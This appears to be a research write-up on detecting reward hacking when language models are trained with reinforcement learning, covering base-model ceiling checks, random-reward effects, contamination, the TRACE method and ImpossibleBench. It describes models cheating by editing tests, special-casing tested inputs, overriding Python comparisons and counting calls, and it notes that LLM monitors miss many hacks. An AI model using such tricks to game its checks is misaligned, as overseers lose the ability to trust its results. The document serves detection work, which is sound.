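If a developer tests the base model under poor conditions, the ceiling will be too low and legitimate gains from training can look like hacking. Researchers often make this mistake. In a 2025 blog post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores reported in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning with scores from the models' developers or from standardised tests. In most of the papers, the reported scores were so far below these that the benefit of training was unclear. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the base model did when properly tested.

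*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) reports 64.3% for the same model. The difference suggests that test conditions alone can raise a score by about 15 points. It doesn't show that training achieved nothing, because better test conditions might also have raised the trained model's score.

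### Why a ceiling can be too low

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested how evaluation conditions affect the scores of nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and changing top-p moved it by up to 8. On AIME 2024, running the same model on a different computer cluster moved it by up to 8 points. Short token limits lowered scores by cutting off answers. The best prompt depended on the model. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that one prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training.

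Errors can go in either direction. When Tu and colleagues retested released models under standard conditions, one scored 30.9% on AIME 2024 instead of the reported 46.7%, while another scored 85.7% on a different competition set instead of 79.3%.

At large k, whether errors are random matters more than how common they are. Suppose the base model solves a problem 1% of the time, but the answer checker misses 23% of its correct answers, enough to lower a score of 64.3% to about 49%. If the misses are random, pass@256 on that problem falls only from 92% to 86%. But if a token limit cuts off every correct solution, pass@k is zero however large k is. Errors that always affect the same problems are therefore the most dangerous, especially for the single-problem version of the check.

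Agents that use tools have more ways to fail consistently. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on training a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model for coding and agent work, lists faults that can make a task seem harder than it is, including websites the model can't open, strict memory or time limits, and problems with the sandboxes where it runs code. If a developer measures the ceiling while a tool is broken and then repairs the tool, the model will start to earn legitimate rewards on zero-pass problems.

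A base model may also decline to answer. In a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions both answered, they were almost equally accurate (17.4% and 17.1%). If the base model always declines a question, more samples won't raise its pass@k. A trained model that guesses will sometimes be right, and the check will flag those successes even though training added no knowledge.

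The verifier can also lower the measured ceiling by rejecting correct answers. This would have happened in Wu and colleagues' comparison if they had not broadened the answer extraction. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a verifier were correct. The most common causes were differences in language, formatting or notation. Models learn to avoid such rejections, and in one experiment a model switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

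### What random rewards reveal about the baseline

*Spurious Rewards* reports that GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement probably came from abilities the base model already had. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

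Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- **Clipping.** GRPO clips its updates to limit how far each one can change the model. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues saw a similar drift in a choice between two equally good actions, where GRPO moved towards the one that was more likely at the start.
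- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems in pre-training, and random rewards may help it recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a mechanism of this kind. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only correct rewards gave stable gains on problems the model had not seen.
- **Model strength.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping mainly makes a model's outputs less varied, which is not enough by itself to improve accuracy. Gupta and Joshi summarise its argument as being that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family also improve.

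Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The size of the effect matters more for the ceiling check than its cause. Training that gives a base model no information about correctness can raise its measured accuracy by 20 points.

A large k makes up for most of this error. Training with correct rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, to about 78.5%. In the overtraining experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the same base model had a pass@4 of 83.8%. The settings differed, but the whole gain appears to be within what the base model could already reach in four tries.

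Random rewards might also help to measure a ceiling. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses them to find out how well a model can perform after further training without feedback on correctness. A developer could briefly train a copy of the base model on random rewards, sample from the copy, and remove any problems it solves from the zero-pass list. No one appears to have tried this, and it may not work for every model. The effect also depended strongly on the prompt in that paper's experiments, where training an OLMo-2 model on random tokens had very different results with and without a mathematics instruction before the tokens.

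Contamination can make the ceiling too high or too low. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem's text and asked them to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer on 58% of MATH-500 problems but on none from AIME 2025, which is strong evidence that it had memorised much of the older set. A memorised answer that appears in the base model's samples counts as a pass, which raises the ceiling and lets more hacks go undetected. If the model recalls the answer too rarely for it to appear in the samples, training can make recall more frequent, pushing reward above the ceiling and causing a false alarm. Running the same completion test on the training problems would show which ones make the ceiling unreliable.

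### A procedure for running the check

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step deals with a known source of error.

1. Choose the problems and k before training. The planned number of rollouts per problem is a reasonable k.
2. Sample the base model under training conditions, with the same prompt, temperature, top-p, token limit, tools, time limits and software. Save every response.
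3. Score each response with both the verifier and a trusted grader, and read some of the responses on which they disagree.
4. List the zero-pass problems under each grader. Look through some of the failures for cut-off answers, unusual formats, refusals and broken tools, and repeat step 2 if these are common.
5. During training, track the share of total reward that comes from problems on the trusted grader's zero-pass list. This list includes problems that the base model passed only by hacking, which the verifier's list leaves out.
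6. When that share rises, read a random sample of the accepted rollouts on those problems. If a tenth of them are hacks, 29 rollouts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The trusted grader in step 3 also makes errors. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* replayed 100 test answers through two mathematics checkers. A widely used one, math-verify, accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number without properly giving it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify. It accepted every correct answer in this test, but it might reject some in a wider range of formats, which would make the ceiling too low.

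The share of reward from zero-pass problems (step 5) can reveal hacks that the total reward does not. In the earlier example of 100 problems, the hacked run's total reward stayed below the ceiling at k = 256, but the hack raised the expected share from about 0.3% to 4.6%. However, honest learning on those problems could cause the same rise.

Developers also need to repeat the measurement when the problems change. Reflection changed its mix of training data five times during the run and removed tasks where it had seen new hacks. A ceiling measured only at the start would soon have been based on a different mix of problems from the reward.

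### What the sampling costs

The check is affordable for short written answers. One published mathematics training set contains 24,379 problems, so 256 samples of each would produce about 6.2 million responses. If each response has 1,000 tokens, and one GPU generates 5,000 tokens a second and costs $3 an hour, sampling would take about 350 GPU-hours and cost about $1,000. With 16,000-token responses, it would cost about $17,000 at the same speed.

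The developer can generate fewer responses by moving on from a problem as soon as the trusted grader accepts one. This still shows which problems have no pass in 256 tries. For problems with the same mix of difficulty as the 100-problem example, it would cut the number of responses by about two-thirds.

Agent tasks take much more compute to sample. Reflection trained on nearly one million tasks and generated more than 100 million rollouts, with a median duration of about 12 minutes. Drawing 256 samples for every task would take about 256 million rollouts, probably more than the training run. A random selection of 10,000 tasks would take only 2.6 million rollouts but could easily miss a hack that works on just a few tasks.

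### How much an alarm should change a developer's mind

In the earlier invented example of 1,000 runs, 10% of which contained serious hacking, the check raised 60 true alarms and 180 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance of hacking from 10% to

60 / (60 + 180) = 25%.

If the check stays silent, the chance falls to about 5%. The table shows how these results change with other assumptions.

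| Chance of hacking before the check | Hacked runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Chance after an alarm | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1% |
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 57% | 4% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

When hacking is uncommon, reducing false alarms does more to make an alarm informative than catching more hacks does, which is a good reason to measure the ceiling carefully. The last row might describe a developer who already knows that the verifier is weak, in which case the absence of an alarm provides little reassurance.

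A second test can settle many of the remaining cases. Suppose it detects 80% of hacked runs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If it also flags the run, the chance of hacking rises from 25% to 84%. If it does not, the chance falls to about 7%. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a memorised answer could cause errors in both.

### Tests to run after an alarm

The simplest follow-up is to regrade the flagged rollouts with stricter tests that the model could not see or change. The new tests need checking first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models wrongly rejected the known correct solution.

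Another option is to alter the problem so that an honest method still works but a shortcut fails, as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains in their puzzles. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths problems whose problem number was secretly the answer. Its accuracy was 75.2% with the correct number, 19.6% with no number and 1.3% with a wrong one. A model trained without these hints scored about 27% in all three cases.

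The written reasoning may not show that a model is using such a shortcut. In one example, the model made a mistake in its working and still arrived at the hidden answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues therefore developed TRACE, which measures how much of its reasoning a model needs in order to earn the reward. It works in four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
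2. Make the model answer immediately at each point. For mathematics, they sampled five answers each time.
3. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if its area is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

A model that has found the answer through a shortcut earns the reward early, which gives a large area. On the mathematics problems with hidden answers, TRACE had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96 across four models. F1 combines the share of hacks that a test finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the full reasoning scored between 0.52 and 0.76. In coding, TRACE scored only 0.59 to 0.65 but still beat a model that read the reasoning.

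TRACE complements the ceiling check because it tests for a different sign of hacking, which is earning the reward early in the reasoning. A model that has learned to solve a zero-pass problem will usually need most of its reasoning to reach the answer. But a memorised answer would also earn the reward early, and an easy guess might too. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that TRACE suits only tasks that require extended reasoning. Like a ceiling graded by the verifier, it becomes less sensitive if the model already hacks before training. The researchers expect that a model trained to lower its TRACE score would learn to delay the hack until the end of its reasoning, so developers should keep the score out of the reward.

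### Problems with no honest solution

The honest ceiling on unsolvable problems is zero, whatever the base model could have learned. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built such problems for *ImpossibleBench* by having a language model alter the tests of existing coding benchmarks. For SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects, they kept a task only if both the original correct repair and an empty submission failed the altered tests. This removed 8.8% of the tasks with one changed value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They did not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which had no standard solutions.

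GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, but only 2.9% of the corresponding LiveCodeBench tasks. Models cheated by editing the tests, writing special code for the tested inputs, changing how Python compares values, or counting function calls so that the same input could give different results. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero. Making them read-only stopped models from editing them but left the other methods available.

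A developer could mix a few such tasks into training as a permanent alarm. Scores on these tasks should not count towards the model's updates, or training would reward the hacks. If the model hacks in 1% of rollouts on these tasks, about 300 rollouts give a 95% chance of catching at least one hack.

The hacking rate on these tasks won't match the rate on ordinary problems, partly because a model may cheat more when it is stuck. The rate also depends heavily on the prompt, as in EleutherAI's experiments. On one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. Unsolvable tasks don't reveal some hacks. For example, the sort-and-index function from the list exercise passes because the tests are incomplete, and it would fail a test that expects a wrong value.

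### How Reflection reviews suspicious passes

Reflection used several of these methods in training Beam. On software and terminal tasks, a language model reviewed the final work of rollouts that had passed the verifier. If it judged a rollout to be a hack, the rollout lost its reward for correctness but kept its penalty for length, so it received no more reward than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection updated the reviewer's instructions as new hacks appeared. It also monitored Beam's reasoning for signs that the model intended to hack, but did not train against what it found.

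For software tasks, other reviewers examined groups of rollouts. When no rollout in a group succeeded, they checked whether the task was really difficult or had faulty instructions, environment or grading. They also checked whether suspicious passes had exploited gaps in the tests. A developer could use both reviews for the ceiling check, applying the first to zero-pass problems before training and the second to any of these that the model later solves.

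Reflection also removed many problems that would make the check unreliable. It filtered out mathematics and science questions with easily guessed answers, such as yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, because they can teach a model to guess instead of reason. For terminal tasks, it had an agent try to earn full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution, and dropped every task where the agent succeeded. It also discarded terminal tasks that a strong model could not solve in a set number of attempts. This probably reduced the number of zero-pass problems, though it may also have removed some hard but valid ones.

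Even with these precautions, a large rise in reward can be normal. Beam reliably solved about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. The reviewers can also miss hacks. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on known cases of cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.
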